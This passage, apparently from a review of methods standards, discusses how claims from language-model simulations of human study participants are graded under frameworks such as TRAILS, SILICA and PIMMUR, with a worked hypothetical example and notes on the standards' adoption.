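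Suppose that groups in the standard version end at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between groups. For 30 groups, the 90% confidence interval for the difference from the human figure runs from about 2 to 8 points. The simulation passes with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 5. Suppose also that groups who see individual contributions end at 35%, and that this effect has the same direction in every layout and model.

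On the TRAILS card, the effect would be robust within the tested conditions. In SILICA, it could reach Tier 2 but not Tier 3, because Tier 3 covers only effects already measured in people, and this example has no human result for the new rule. The match in the standard version is some reason to take the predicted 15-point effect seriously, but models that start a game like people often react differently to a new rule. The researcher could therefore report an effect in these models and a prediction about people. A finding about people would require human groups to play both versions. If the effect had disappeared when the persona was written as a bulleted list, even the prediction would have had little support.

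### Signs of adoption

The clearest figures on use come from Liu and colleagues, who developed HumanStudyProgram. They report that 23 research teams contacted them within a week of its release. They began working with four, which have together converted more than 100 papers into programs. One team is testing whether models can stand in for people in research on international business, and another is using the tool to find problems in experiments before recruiting participants. Contacting the developers is a much weaker sign of adoption than publishing a study that follows the standard, but all four collaborations had lasted more than two months.

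Standards writers have also begun to use one another's work. Downes and colleagues classify papers by the three levels of claim in TRAILS. The PIMMUR auditors cite Ye and colleagues' work on prompt sensitivity, and they repeated two of their own five redesigns with reworded prompts. Their large audit gives little evidence about whether other researchers have adopted the PIMMUR principles, because it covers papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and many of these came out too early to follow the principles, which first appeared in 2025.
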